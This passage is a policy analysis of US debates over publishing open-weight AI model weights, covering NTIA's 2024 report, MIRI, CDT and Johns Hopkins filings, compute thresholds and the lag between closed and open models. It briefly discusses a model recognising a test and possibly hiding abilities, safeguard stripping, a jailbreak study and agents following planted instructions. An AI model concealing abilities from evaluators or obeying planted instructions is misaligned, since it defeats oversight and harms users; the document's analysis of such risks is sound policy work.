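Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out the standard case for regulating advanced models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to keep a model from causing harm once people are using it, and that models spread quickly through publication, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and enforcement, possibly including licensing. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so the suspicion a16z raised applies to them too.

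MIRI pressed the point about unexpected abilities hardest. It said that no method could reliably determine before training what a model will be able to do, or rule out an ability afterwards, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had called prediction a "fun guessing game". CDT replied that improvement looks steady when researchers choose better measures. This answers only part of the objection, because researchers can't use a smooth curve on a general test to predict when a model will first be able to guide a novice through a particular laboratory procedure.

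Testing a finished model is not enough, because people keep finding ways to improve its performance. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that techniques such as better prompting, fine-tuning and access to tools often improve a model's scores as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. Before release, a developer cannot test for techniques that other people invent later. If the model is closed, the developer can test it again and withdraw it.

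A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. MIRI cited an early example from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Asked to find one sentence hidden in a long document, the model wrote that the sentence looked out of place and that someone might be testing it. This was harmless, but a model that recognizes tests could hide an ability during them.

MIRI therefore wanted developers to answer three questions with scientific rigor:

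- Did the tests draw out everything the model can do?
- Do the tasks in the tests measure the dangerous ability itself?
- Do the tests cover every way in which the model could cause unacceptable harm?

No developer could have answered all three questions in 2024, and the last may be unanswerable, since nobody can list every possible harm. If MIRI meant the questions as conditions for publishing any powerful model, it was in practice asking for a ban. Its own standard for misuse was less demanding. MIRI thought a developer could consider a model safe if capable evaluators, including outsiders, had good reason to think they had drawn out its full abilities and still got no meaningful help with dangerous tasks.

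### How much warning the government would get

Most advocates of waiting for evidence assume that dangers will appear first in closed models, giving officials time to act before open-weight models catch up. How much time they would have matters a great deal, and the 2024 filers disagreed about it.

MIRI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about two years, because OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Mixtral had matched it in December 2023. Stability AI, which publishes models, told NTIA that Meta's Llama 2 had rivaled GPT-3.5 after only eight months. The two filers measured from different versions of GPT-3.5 to different open models. The Center for AI Policy used benchmark scores to estimate a lag of a year and a half.

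Later measurements show a shorter lag between open and closed models. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions are unpublished.

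| Source | Date | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | March 2024 | About 2 years |
| Center for AI Policy | March 2024 | About 1.5 years |
| Stability AI | March 2024 | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

The figures for private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. According to the same post, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model, and has grown since.

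Even nine or ten months is little time for a government. The Commerce Department had about that long just to consult the public and write its advisory report. If an agency began writing a rule on the day a closed model first showed a dangerous ability, an open-weight model would probably have the same ability before the rule was finished. This strongly supports the safety organizations' view that the government should settle the rule, the tests and the legal authority in advance.

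The case for restricting release is weaker if the restriction applies only to American developers. If foreign developers publish a comparable model four to ten months later, an American rule delays access by only that long. RAND, which studied the biological risk, told NTIA that any attempt to control open models should consider which foreign actors could re-create them. The delay might still be useful, for example to distribute a vaccine or fix a software flaw, but only if someone has planned how to use it.

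### The case from biology

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted the marginal-risk test, citing Kapoor and colleagues. It agreed that language models in early 2024 did not substantially help people plan biological attacks, but gave three reasons why this was not very reassuring.

The case began with the direction of the results in the OpenAI experiment. Experts who had GPT-4 gave more accurate answers at all five stages of creating a threat, although no single difference was statistically significant. If GPT-4 had made no difference and the five results were independent, all five would favor it by chance about once in 32 tries. The same people did all the tasks, however, so the results weren't independent and the pattern is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. It was still reasonable to expect a better model to help more, and the 2026 experiment on computer-based biology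 tasks confirmed that expectation.

The center also pointed out that no experiment had tested a language model deliberately trained on virology papers, or one combined with a biological design tool. Yet language models could already help people use such tools, for instance to design proteins that bind to the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19.

Its remaining reason concerned the physical barrier that CDT relied on. Scientists can rent time on automated laboratory equipment and control it remotely, and language models had shown some skill at directing laboratory robots. As machines do more of the handwork, an attacker needs less practical laboratory skill. The 2026 trial, in which novices with AI did no better overall at laboratory work, suggests that the barrier still held for mid-2025 models, at least for people working by hand, since the trial didn't test automated equipment.

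The center's best example was Evo, the DNA model that CDT had also used. Evo's makers left out of its training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Less than a month after they published the weights, someone had fine-tuned Evo on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect humans. Those viruses are not known to cause disease, and scientists use them to deliver gene therapy, so this project was benign. But it showed that anyone with the right data could put back what the makers had left out, at a fraction of the original cost, and the center concluded that a developer's decision to leave out an ability is "far from final".

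From this it drew two narrow targets. The government should worry about any AI system that would substantially

1. speed up or simplify the return of viruses with pandemic potential that are extinct or survive only in laboratories or repositories, or
2. enable, speed up or simplify the creation of new or enhanced biological constructs that could start a pandemic.

The center wanted officials to consider mandatory limits on access to models that could do either. It wrote that vaccine developers might still need such a model, but that some people's need for access doesn't justify giving it to everyone.

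The center proposed export controls. Responding to the joint letter, it agreed that open models bring large benefits and that earlier attempts to control software were a cautionary tale. But the signers had conceded that openness can sometimes make risks worse, and the center thought a highly capable biological model might be such a case. It asked the Commerce Department to prepare narrow controls without imposing them. It also noted that the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate controls on materials for biological weapons, exempts software "in the public domain", so the United States would have to act alone or persuade its partners to change the rule.

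This filing is the most convincing on the safety side because it names the abilities that would trigger a restriction and acknowledges that no model was known to have them. It is also the hardest for CDT to oppose because it proposes the narrow tailoring that CDT and its allies had demanded.

### Whether to count computing power

Biden's order required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or basic calculations. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested the same number as a simple threshold. NTIA asked whether it was also useful for published weights.

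MIRI thought it adequate for the moment, for deciding which developers should share safety information. It expected the number to go out of date quickly, because better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. A threshold that is meant to catch the same ability after t months would therefore have to be

10^26 × 2^(−t/8)

After two years, the figure is an eighth of the original, or 1.25 × 10^25, and after four years it is about 1.6 × 10^24. MIRI wanted a regulator with the power and the duty to lower the threshold quickly and to set it using forecasts of where the technology was going.

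Improvements after training make the problem worse. If fine-tuning and other techniques improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, then a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 operations can perform like one trained with 1.25 × 10^26, even though its training stayed below the reporting threshold.

Evo illustrates CDT's objection that computing power does not track specific dangers. The number of parameters is no better a measure. NTIA cited a comparison in which Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed Llama 2 with 70 billion. NTIA also recognized that cheaper training could justify a narrower rule as easily as a broader one. If the threshold keeps falling, it will eventually cover universities and small startups, and at some point too many people will be able to cross it for anyone to enforce it.

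The two sides disagreed less on this point than it appears. MIRI agreed that a direct measure of dangerous ability would be better than computing power. Computing power is still a fair way to choose which models to test, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It would be a bad trigger for a ban on publication, and MIRI did not propose using it alone for that purpose.

### Five points of disagreement

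| Question | Safety organizations | Digital-rights groups |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove the case? | MIRI: the developer must be confident that no significant harm will follow | CDT: the government must show an added risk |
| What is the baseline? | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security: the internet and existing biology software, with allowance for better models soon. MIRI: significant harm, whatever else is available | CDT: closed models, the internet and smaller models that are harder to contain |
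| Act on the model or its use? | The model, since nobody can supervise its use after publication | Mostly the use, through existing law and controls on materials |
| Before or after release? | Before | Mostly after. Public Knowledge adds optional certification before release |
| Is training computation a fair trigger? | MIRI: for sharing safety information, yes, if the threshold keeps falling | CDT: it doesn't track specific dangers |

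The answers to the other questions mostly depend on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must prove that a model is safe, the model stays closed when the evidence is uncertain, and someone has to check the proof before release. Requiring the government to prove danger instead allows release under uncertainty, and most of the evidence will then come from use. Each rule favors one outcome, because in 2024 there was not enough evidence to prove that the next generation of models would be either safe or dangerous.

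Whether to regulate a model or its use depends largely on the kind of harm. Regulating use is the right approach for a biased hiring tool, because regulators can inspect the employer and a court can compensate a rejected applicant. In a pandemic, there is no employer to inspect, and no court could compensate the victims. Much of the apparent conflict between the two sides disappears if each is read as discussing the harms it knows best.

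### One model under each side's rules

A hypothetical American company has trained a language model with 30 billion parameters and wants to publish the weights. Before release, it removes the safeguards, as an attacker would, and asks novices to answer questions about growing and modifying dangerous viruses.

| What the novices could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The internet only | 10% |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards on | 14% |
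| The best open-weight model already published | 18% |
| The new model, with its safeguards removed | 30% |

Under MIRI's rule, the model's meaningful help with a dangerous task is enough to bar the company from publishing it. Researchers could still study the model on the company's computers.

The Johns Hopkins center would want the model tested for the center's two target abilities, because a model could give written answers about viruses without substantially helping anyone make one. If the model had either ability, the center would favor binding limits on who could use it, provided that the risks exceeded the benefits and no equivalent was available from places beyond U.S. reach.

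Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, proposed staged release to NTIA. The company would first offer the model through an API, and would publish the weights only after a long enough period without substantial harm and only if it was confident enough in its risk management. This model would stay behind the API, because the company already knows of a risk that it cannot manage after publication.

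Under The Future Society's approach, the government would set thresholds beforehand. A result of 30 percent would put the model in a risk category with its own required safeguards, so neither the developer nor an official would have to improvise.

CDT said in 2024 that evidence of added risk was missing, but here the company has produced some. The new model beats the best published one by 12 points and the best supervised one by 16. The joint letter says the government should then choose among many remedies and fit them to the harm. CDT would probably look first at DNA synthesis screening and at what happens in a laboratory, since novices who can answer questions may still fail at the lab work. It might accept a license with deadlines and court review. But someone has to hold the model back while officials decide, and CDT's plan to monitor the market would not do that. Under 2024 law, the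 company could have published the model the same day it read the results.

Under Public Knowledge's proposal, the company would seek certification and presumably fail. It could then publish anyway and accept strict liability for foreseeable harm. That liability is a serious deterrent for most products, but not when the harm is a pandemic, because a company worth a billion dollars can lose only a billion dollars, and the damage might be thousands of times greater. Public Knowledge was thinking of cars and medical advice, and its proposal needs an exception for harms that no developer could pay for.

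If a company abroad had instead already published a model that scored 29 percent, the American release would add one percentage point, and by CDT's test it should go ahead. The Johns Hopkins center would doubt that an export control was worth imposing. MIRI's rule would still forbid publication because it doesn't depend on what others have published. CDT's test suits a decision about this one release, while MIRI's rule makes sense for all developers if governments can get enough of them to follow it.

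### What both sides could accept

In the hypothetical case, every rule depends on testing. CDT asked for public investment in sound evaluations, the Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to develop evaluations for the two biological abilities it had named, and MIRI wanted external evaluators. None of this requires settling the debate over openness.

Both sides also wanted the government to track what models can do. CDT, which called this market surveillance, would look for evidence that might justify a rule. The Center for AI Policy, which called it monitoring and forecasting, already had a rule in mind and wanted to know when to apply it.

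Staged release suits the marginal-risk test better than either side acknowledged, because it produces evidence while the developer can still act on it. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the full model in November, and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics have since cited GPT-2 as an example of exaggerated fear, but a delay is useful even when it turns up no misuse. However, an API stage tests a model only with its safeguards on. Six months without apparent misuse is weak evidence of what people will do after they remove the safeguards, so the developer also has to run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI later ran on gpt-oss.

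DNA synthesis screening is the easiest point of agreement. It was a main part of CDT's answer on biological weapons. The Johns Hopkins center did not discuss it in this filing but has promoted it elsewhere. Screening works whether an attacker's plan came from an open model, a closed one or a library. The center's argument about automation would also support screening by laboratories that people hire remotely, which can likewise check who the customer is and what the order would make.

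### The safety organizations since 2024

The Center for AI Policy kept filing comments into 2025 on the Trump administration's AI plan, testing in government purchasing, and federal guidance about the misuse of dual-use models. It then ran short of money, and in May 2025 its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, publicly appealed for donations, warning that the group would otherwise have to shut down within about a month.

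The larger safety organizations have shifted their focus from the publication of powerful models to their creation. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support. The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training. Publishing weights would be a secondary concern under such an agreement, but it would still make the limits harder to enforce, because anyone could use a published model as a starting point for further training.

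Others, such as Concordia AI in its 2026 framework, have taken up the narrower question of thresholds for open-weight models.

The Johns Hopkins center's forecast about biology came true quickly. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, the research organization behind Evo, published Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters and exceeds the size threshold in Biden's definition. Its makers again left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data. Later that year James Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on viruses that infect people and recovered some of the predictive ability that the omission was supposed to prevent.

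## What NTIA recommended and what became of it

CDT, MIRI and the Johns Hopkins center disagreed about who should have to prove what, but all of them wanted more testing of models, and NTIA took a position close to that. In its report of July 30, 2024, NTIA advised President Biden not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being, and to build up the government's ability to notice a dangerous model and respond to it.

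### Three options

| Option | What the government would do | NTIA's case for it | NTIA's case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Ban or license publication, control exports of weights, require staged release, or limit apps and APIs | Makes biological weapons harder to design; denies rival states a base to build on | Hinders safety research; pushes talent abroad; leaves other countries' models untouched; may violate the First Amendment |
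| Monitor and prepare | Gather evidence on open and closed models and keep the means to act | Gives officials time to hire and learn; allows narrower measures | Costs money; burdens small firms; could expose trade secrets; may achieve little if officials do it badly |
| Accept or promote openness | Leave release to developers, or support it with subsidies and purchasing | Burdens developers least; helps small firms and academics | Leaves the government less able to understand or reduce new risks |

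NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them. It concluded that the evidence was not enough to show definitively either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It also argued that a ban would prevent researchers from gathering more evidence, because they learn about open-weight models by using them.

This finding favors open release by default, because developers can go on publishing model weights while neither proposition can be proved. NTIA wrote that limits on access "should require significant evidence of risk", which puts the burden of proof on those seeking limits, as CDT wanted and MIRI did not.

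The finding also depends on how NTIA defined marginal risk. A risk qualified only if it was greater for published weights than for closed models, greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller models or other technology, and greater for future releases than for those already public. NTIA did warn that the existence of unsafe models doesn't make it wise to publish another that is equally unsafe.

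The condition about smaller models excluded the best-documented harm. NTIA found that open models had increased the marginal risk of sexual images of children, and of adults who had not consented, compared with both closed models and older tools. But people make these images with small models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, one of NTIA's examples, which has 860 million parameters, far below the size in Biden's definition. NTIA therefore cited the images as a reason not to restrict large models, since the restrictions would not cover the small models used to make them. That is a fair reading of the task Biden had set. Still, NTIA's finding of "insufficient evidence" applied only to large models, and its own analysis indicated that some small ones had increased the risk of harm.

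NTIA wrote that no current model gave more help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than information on the internet. That claim was too strong, because the RAND and OpenAI experiments were too small to rule out such help. The error did little to weaken the recommendation, because NTIA expected future models to be different and planned for that.

### Collecting, evaluating and acting

NTIA admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks. Its plan was a three-step cycle.

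Although the inquiry was about open-weight models, NTIA's plan for collecting evidence focused mostly on closed ones, so it fell heavily on companies like OpenAI. NTIA expected open-weight models to match the capabilities of the best closed models within months or years, so it treated closed models as a leading indicator of what open-weight models would be able to do. It wanted the government to encourage audits of certain closed models, and to require them where it had the authority. It also wanted independent researchers to get access to some closed models.

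NTIA also wanted the government to set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their developers publish the weights, and to make the results public where possible. This was its largest concession to the safety organizations. But NTIA did not say that developers would have to withhold the weights of a model with bad results.

For each risk, including unlikely ones, officials would keep a file listing indicators, a threshold for each, and possible responses if an indicator crossed its threshold. Indicators could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings or a measurement of racial bias. They could also be social, such as how widely people had adopted a system or how easily they could buy a material that is dangerous in combination with AI.

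To evaluate the evidence, officials would compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also measure what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. Restrictions work best during that time, because the ability may be impossible to withdraw once an open-weight model has it.

Officials would also need a better way to decide which models to watch. NTIA listed ten factors, including the quality of the training data and how hard it would be to reproduce, the number of people a model affects, and its measured performance on particular tasks. It accepted computing power as a first filter. CDT had objected to computing power as a measure of specific dangers, and MIRI had defended it as a rough way to pick models for scrutiny, so both could probably accept NTIA's position.

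Officials would act once marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits. The harshest response would stop a developer from offering a model to the public, even through an API. A milder one would forbid publishing the weights but allow a hosted version. The government could also require hosting platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites. Many of NTIA's other suggestions were unrelated to weights, including limits on physical materials, better email filters against phishing, stronger privacy law, and support for victims of AI-generated abuse.

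### NTIA's worked example

An appendix to the report applies the method to one risk, that AI could increase the number of people able to make a weapon. NTIA presented it as an illustration, not a proposal. It uses two indicators, the training a person needs in order to make the weapon with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. In the table below,

- A means restricting the weights of specific classes of model, along with access to closed models;
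- B means restricting the materials;
- C means controlling how customers fine-tune closed models through an API.

| Where someone can get the materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C | B or C |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | B |
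| Specialist supplier, light regulation | A, B or C | A, B or C | A or B | Nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | A | A | Nothing | Nothing |

If a model lets someone with a master's degree in the relevant field make a weapon from supplies that a specialist company sells without legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the supplies. If the weapon needs heavily regulated materials and the model could still guide an average person through making it, the government should consider restricting only the models, presumably because it already controls the materials.

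The example combines CDT's preferred remedy, control of materials, with the safety organizations' remedy, control of models, and includes a rule for choosing between them, which neither side had offered.

But the table omits part of NTIA's own test. Evaluators would consider how much extra help a model gives, but the table doesn't show whether an equivalent model is already public. If one is, restricting the next release does little, and B may be the only useful response in most of the cells. Adding a third indicator, the capability of the best model already published, would fix this.

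The 2026 laboratory trial is also more relevant to the table than the tests of written knowledge, because the table's columns describe people who can make something. Judging by the trial, mid-2025 models had not reached the "average person" column, at least for viruses. The trial provides no evidence about people with master's degrees.

### Whom NTIA cited, and for what

NTIA's report has 286 notes, many of which quote the public comments. CDT's comment appears in twelve of them, the civil-rights coalition's in six, Public Knowledge's and OTI's in four each, and EPIC's in three. Among the safety organizations, the Johns Hopkins center appears in five notes, the Center for AI Policy, the Future of Life Institute, the Transformative Futures Institute and the Future Society appear in one each, and MIRI appears in none.

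| Filer | What NTIA cited it for | Request that NTIA's advice matched | Request that NTIA left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Marginal risk, audits, monoculture, free speech | No restriction without evidence; watch for a future danger line | Procedural safeguards for any license |
| Civil-rights coalition | Discrimination, the power of cloud companies, withdrawal of openness | Audits; attention to data and code as well as weights | Duties on employers and vendors to test before use |
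| Public Knowledge | Marginal risk, gatekeeping by dominant firms | Flexible oversight; public computing power for research | Certification, the liability safe harbor, an expert AI agency |
| OTI | Degrees of openness, marginal risk, abusive images | Transparency for closed models too | Software liability rules |
| EPIC | Political deepfakes, disinformation, privacy attacks | Stronger data privacy protections | An answer on whether assessment or liability is the greater hurdle |
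| Johns Hopkins center | Marginal risk, the biological model Evo, untested combinations of tools | Attention to biological models of any size | Export controls drafted in advance |
| Center for AI Policy | A lag of 1.5 years between closed and open models | Tracking of that lag | Keeping the weights of high-risk models private |
| MIRI | Nothing | Outside evaluation | Burden of proof on the developer |

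A few of the citations are odd. NTIA wrote that accessible weights help regulators and researchers oversee AI, and cited a comment by the AI risk researcher Anthony Barrett. In the quoted passage, Barrett had made the opposite point, that people can easily strip the safeguards from published models. NTIA also supported a sentence about future systems trained on weapons data with an EPIC footnote about privacy attacks and the deletion of models. The sentence and the footnote share only the idea that a model can disclose what it learned.

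The Johns Hopkins center fared worse. NTIA quoted its request that export controls be drafted in advance, but only in a note supporting the remark that the harms and benefits of any specific use are uncertain. NTIA did not include the proposal in its recommendations, although it named the export control law as one authority that might support restrictions.

MIRI's absence is simpler to explain, because NTIA dealt with loss of control, MIRI's main subject, only in a note to its glossary. It called the risk "as-yet speculative", observed that AI agents could not yet reliably perform complex tasks, and declined to go further. This was defensible in July 2024, but it left one of the three dangers in Biden's definition without real analysis.

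### Agreement is not influence

A match in the table above between a group's request and NTIA's recommendation doesn't show that the group influenced NTIA, which could have reached the same position on its own.

On marginal risk, the groups at most reinforced a decision that NTIA had largely made. Its administrator, Alan Davidson, had publicly endorsed the idea before the deadline. NTIA's note on it cites the joint letter, but also quotes 17 comments, including those of Microsoft, Meta and the US Chamber of Commerce. The runway is a similar case. The Center for AI Policy is the first source in NTIA's note on the lag, but several other filers also gave estimates because NTIA's request had asked for them.

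NTIA cited no comment for its claim that restricting physical materials may sometimes be the better answer. It cited an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, *AI safety is not a model property*, for the related claim that the right measure may not concern the model at all. CDT had argued much the same about fairness, and its staff had worked with Kapoor on the marginal-risk paper. The idea may have reached NTIA from several sources.

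The coalition has the best claim to have added something to NTIA's analysis. NTIA warned that published weights might create a false impression of competition while a few companies still controlled the computing power. NTIA's note on this begins with the coalition's point that no rule requires cloud companies to host open models, and that they might favor their own. Most of the industry filers had no reason to make this specific argument. But NTIA also cited the paper by Widder, West and Whittaker on which the coalition had drawn, so the coalition may only have relayed the paper's ideas.

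The Johns Hopkins center can also fairly claim to have influenced NTIA's report. It told NTIA how quickly someone had fine-tuned Evo on viruses that infect humans. NTIA repeated this in a note and wrote that discussions of dual-use foundation models should also cover sufficiently capable biological tools of any size, which goes beyond the definition in Biden's executive order.

CDT's free-speech argument had little effect, though NTIA took it seriously enough to cite Rozenshtein's rebuttal. NTIA said that any restriction would need constitutional analysis, which it left to others. In a note, it suggested that a limit based on a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control would face fewer legal challenges than one based on expression. This is close to what CDT's critics had argued, and it would help someone drafting a future restriction more than anything CDT wrote on the point.

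### How the groups reacted

Public Knowledge welcomed the report the day it came out. Its senior policy counsel, Nick Garcia, called the recommendation to preserve openness an important policy landmark and noted that the group had asked for flexible regulation. He said NTIA had found many of the supposed justifications for restrictions unsupported by concrete evidence, which is true but covers only half the finding. He did not mention the group's proposals on certification and liability, which NTIA had passed over.

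The ACLU did not sign the joint letter, but its senior policy counsel, Cody Venzke, defended NTIA's recommendations. *NTIA's Balanced Approach* (Venzke, 2024) rejected the charge that the agency was merely waiting to see what happened. Venzke thought the most important recommendation was to pay for people and infrastructure that could assess harms as they arose. Venzke also insisted that open models should get no "free pass", that developers and deployers should face suitable regulation, and that the government should prohibit uses whose harm nobody can reduce, such as facial recognition or discriminatory hiring tools.

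Venzke therefore supported bans on uses and opposed bans on publication, a distinction that suits hiring tools better than pandemics.

The safety organizations' main objection, made to NTIA in March, was that the government would learn of a danger too late to prevent it. NTIA conceded in its summary that, unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restrictions "might arise only after" developers had built or released the models in question. Most studies examine models that are already out, so they provide little evidence about future ones.

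The phrase "built or released" allows for evidence from closed models, which would leave the government time to act. If the evidence comes from an open-weight model, it is too late to restrict that model's weights. NTIA proposed monitoring closed models and testing open ones before release, but this could work only if the next administration paid for the work and kept the authority to act.

### What the next administration kept

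President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not cancel the advice in NTIA's finished report, but it removed several things the advice relied on. These included the order's campaign to hire AI specialists and its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make such reports regular but had not completed it. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also lost its legal force.

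A week before the revocation, BIS issued the kind of rule the joint letter had warned about, but exempted open-weight models. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mostly concerned chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS explained that, for the moment, the benefits of letting developers publish weights were greater than the risks.

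BIS also exempted closed models that open-weight ones had already surpassed, so each strong open release would have raised the baseline and exempted more closed models. Under the exemptions, a company might need a license to send its best weights to one data center abroad but could publish them to the entire world without one. This made sense only as long as developers kept their most dangerous models closed, as BIS assumed they would.

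The digital-rights groups got the outcome they wanted when the government first regulated model weights, but they may not have caused it. BIS would have had trouble controlling published files anyway, because US export rules generally don't cover published information.

On March 14, 2025, while the rule was still on the books, CDT asked the new administration to keep open models out of any export restrictions. It made the request in a filing on the AI Action Plan, which Trump had ordered in January. CDT (2025) quoted both halves of NTIA's finding and reported growing agreement that officials should monitor open models instead of suppressing them, also citing a bipartisan House task force. CDT adapted its case to the new administration. The filing opens by praising principles from Trump's first term and cites an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation in its argument about market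 concentration.

The larger change was in CDT's argument about China. In 2024 CDT had said that restrictions would give foreign developers a better chance. After DeepSeek published R1, CDT argued that restrictions might actively harm national security, because businesses would build on Chinese models that repeat government talking points and might contain backdoors. The talking points were easy to demonstrate, but CDT raised backdoors only as a possibility, and it had criticized advocates of restriction for reasoning that way about biological weapons.

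CDT wrote that open development "is not risk-free" and that the government should start developing ways to decide whether restrictions might be necessary later. It asked the government to fund testing at NIST, the standards agency, and to consider what information open developers should share. NTIA's plan was similar in outline but also included thresholds.

BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would rescind the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with other countries. BIS objected to the controls on chips and allies, not to the exemption for published weights. But the withdrawal left the government without its only rule that distinguished closed from published weights.

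### The AI Action Plan and federal testing

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, went further than NTIA toward the option of promoting openness. The plan says that the choice between open and closed release is "fundamentally up to the developer", and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Its reasons were geopolitical, since open models could become global standards in business and research. The plan also calls for easier access to computing power for researchers, including through the National AI Research Resource, a public program that CDT had asked the administration to support.

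Although NTIA had designed the monitoring cycle, the plan gave it the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

The plan assigned part of the cycle to another body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly NIST's AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed in June 2025. CAISI was to evaluate advanced models for national security risks and examine foreign models for backdoors and censorship. The plan also called for stronger screening of DNA orders, which CDT had prioritized over controls on weights. It set no thresholds like NTIA's, at which officials would have to consider restricting a model.

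CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek is an example of what the testing became. It compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted.

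The figure for planted instructions is useful to a company choosing a model, because its own system could be attacked this way. The 94 percent figure is weaker evidence about misuse than it seems. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so stronger safeguards in R1 would have slowed a determined criminal only a little. For NTIA's purpose, the important question was what a model can do without safeguards, compared with the tools people already have.

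CAISI was also testing models after their release. Such tests can measure how far DeepSeek trails, which is one of NTIA's indicators, but no American test could have influenced whether DeepSeek published, since the company is in China.

### Action in 2026

In 2026 the federal government did intervene in access to powerful models, but the models were closed. The Commerce Department issued an order over Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and the government approved early customers for GPT-5.6. These actions correspond to the harsher options on NTIA's list, which included limits on APIs. NTIA also wanted officials to set thresholds beforehand and weigh benefits against risks. That preparation was missing in 2026, and the framework behind the decisions was still unpublished in October.

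The 2026 measures applied only to companies that host their own models. If an ability is dangerous enough to justify cutting off a closed model, the government also needs a plan for when an open-weight model has it. NTIA's approach was meant to give the government time to make one.

The focus on open weights shifted to who makes them. The House chairs' November recommendations on Chinese models, which are not law, would regulate American buyers' use of published weights and leave American developers free to publish.

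In 2024 NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. It hoped that foreign adoption of American models would spread democratic values, but worried that rivals would build on them. Its fear that open release would help China's developers was reasonable, and it cited evidence that Chinese labs had copied the design and training methods of Meta's Llama models. But neither NTIA nor most of the filers foresaw how soon American companies would build on Chinese models, as they were doing by late 2026.

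### The runway, measured

NTIA gave no figure of its own for the lag between closed and open models, and Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI told it that no reliable general estimate was possible. The latest measurements of the lag are four months, from Epoch AI, and eight to ten months, on private tests.

A restriction can work only if

time to notice the danger + time to decide + time to take effect < the runway

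BIS allowed companies 120 days between publishing the diffusion rule and its main compliance date, which is a realistic value for the last term on the left. If Epoch AI's figure is right, that period alone uses up all the available time. If the longer figure is right, officials would have four to six months left to detect the ability, confirm it and write a rule. Emergency orders are much faster, as Anthropic learned in June 2026, but they don't include the public process that the digital-rights groups wanted.

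The calculation supports the Johns Hopkins center's request for controls drafted in advance. NTIA's cycle allowed for this, because each file on a risk was supposed to include possible responses. Testing closed models before their release would also help, because the time to prepare would then start earlier.

An average lag can overstate or understate the lag on a particular task, because open-weight models may catch up quickly at writing code and slowly at something that depends on secret data. NTIA recognized that the lag would vary, and wanted officials to compare models on complex tasks over time and to track their persistent limitations as well as their scores.

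NTIA's indicator assumes that closed models reach a capability before open ones do. That is usually true of chatbots, but academic labs make most biological design tools and tend to publish them. When such a lab has the leading tool and releases its weights at once, there is no lead time to measure and no earlier closed model to learn from. Testing before publication is then the only part of NTIA's plan that could catch the danger in time.
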